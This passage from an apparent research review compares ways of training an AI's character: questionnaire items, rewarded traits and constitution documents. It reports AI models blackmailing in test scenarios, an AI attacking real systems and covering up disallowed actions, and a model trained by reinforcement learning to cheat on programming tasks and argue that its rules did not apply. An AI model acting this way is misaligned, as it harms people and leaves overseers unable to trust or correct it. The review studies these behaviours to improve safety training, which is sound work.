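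They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. A large mixture of the two lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many showed an AI staying calm in an ordinary but difficult conversation. The researchers think Claude 4 had behaved like AI characters from science fiction because its safety training contained few situations in which a model acts on its own. In line with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

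The benefits of the documents and stories lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmlessness, and most of its conversations contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. The results therefore don't support dropping refusal data. Kutasov and colleagues present their methods as an addition to harmlessness training and don't expect them to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

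### How well character training generalises

Seven months later, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, which makes this judgement harder to dismiss as scepticism about personas. In the same update, Lindsey mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

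Kutasov and colleagues found that training that imitated the test fixed behaviour on that test and little else, which is consistent with the poor generalisation Lindsey describes. They were more hopeful about advice, documents and stories. But Lindsey was writing about Anthropic, which had already used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence that the methods help than Lindsey's judgement, which is more useful as evidence that they don't help everywhere.

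Later training can also undermine a model's trained character. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on short constitutions with rules to avoid harm and never cheat on evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking those rules, either by answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems or by cheating on programming tasks. It learned to do both. Character training slowed how quickly it learned to answer the harmful requests but did not prevent it, and the character-trained models' reasoning often included arguments that the rules didn't cover the request.

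Leaving the rule about harm out of the constitution made no clear difference to this delay. That is mildly encouraging for training without harm data, since the delay seems to have come from something more general than the rule. However, the effect was only a delay, and the model already refused plain harmful requests.

Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference. Their experiments differ too much from those in *Teaching Claude Why* for the results to conflict directly, though they seem to. In one of the constitutions Khursheed and colleagues used, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which is a weak moral argument. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model full answers that included reasoning about each situation, and did not reward it afterwards for breaking its rules. Another Anthropic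 study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. Anthropic summarises the study as evidence that understanding a constitution or model spec improves how models generalise from later alignment training.

OpenAI's fine-tuning result was not a comparison with a model that had used the same amount of computation, although Khursheed and colleagues cite it as one. The evidence that a trained character survives hostile training is weaker than their description suggests.

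### Conduct compared with questionnaire items

LPA and these methods all try to change a broad disposition instead of listing forbidden requests. They differ in almost everything else.

| | LPA | OpenAI's trait training | Anthropic's ethical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the traits | personality questionnaires | concerns in alignment research | Claude's constitution |
| What the model learns from | fixed answers about itself | scores for its own answers to requests | written advice with reasons |
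| Amount of data | 66 statements | 5% of the training mix | 3 million tokens |
| Models | open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | an OpenAI model of unpublished size | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main tests | harmful requests and jailbreaks | deception, reward hacking, health advice and others | blackmail, sabotage, framing |
| Harm in the data | a few mild items | risky situations and pressure to do wrong | ethical dilemmas |

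LPA needs much less data, only a few hundred words of items, and no capable model to write or grade conversations. This also makes it easier to tell where the trained model's safety comes from. OpenAI and Anthropic used language models to write their data, and Anthropic's came from a version of Claude that had already received safety training. Some of that training may carry over to the model trained on the data, as it may with the replies that GPT-4o rewrote for Cheung and Yang.

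There is better evidence of a general change in behaviour for the conversation-based methods. OpenAI measured dozens of behaviours and found improvement in areas absent from the training data. LPA's developers measured mainly refusals and ordinary ability, but they tested against much stronger jailbreaks. OpenAI's 53 evaluations included AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks, but scores there were already close to the maximum. Nobody has published an attack success rate for OpenAI's method on the six tests used for LPA, or tested LPA for deception and reward hacking, so it is unknown how well either method would do on the other's tests.

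OpenAI's results make the general idea behind LPA more plausible, because they show that rewarding good conduct in one area can improve it in others. They are much weaker evidence for training on questionnaire items. OpenAI's experiment rewarded the model for what it did for a user, not for describing itself as truthful, while LPA rewards only the self-description. The health-only run didn't test whether changing a model's self-description changes its conduct, because both its training and its tests involved conduct.

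The traits also differ in purpose. Researchers chose corrigibility and honesty about uncertainty because a safe assistant requires them. The Big Five were meant to describe people, and many of their items have no bearing on safety.

In a comparison closer to a questionnaire, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic turned their documents about Claude into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Training on the documents taught the contents of the constitution better than training on the conversations, and led to slightly better results on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that a model trained on such replies may learn that the assistant makes things up about itself. The replies were far more detailed than "I do not agree with this statement", so the result gives some reason to doubt that self-description is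 the best format, though it doesn't show that shorter replies are useless.

Questionnaire items could still be a useful starting point. Maiya and colleagues turned about ten first-person statements into thousands of examples of behaviour, and developers could do the same with items such as "I take advantage of others". To measure how much the format matters, researchers could train one copy of a model on the fixed answers, a second on the same answers with reasons, and a third on conversations in which the assistant has a chance to take advantage of someone and doesn't. They would give each copy the same amount of training and test all three on harmful requests, over-refusal and deception. They would need to write the conversations without a safety-trained model, or at least give all three copies data from the same one, to avoid crediting the items with safety that came from the model that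 wrote the data.
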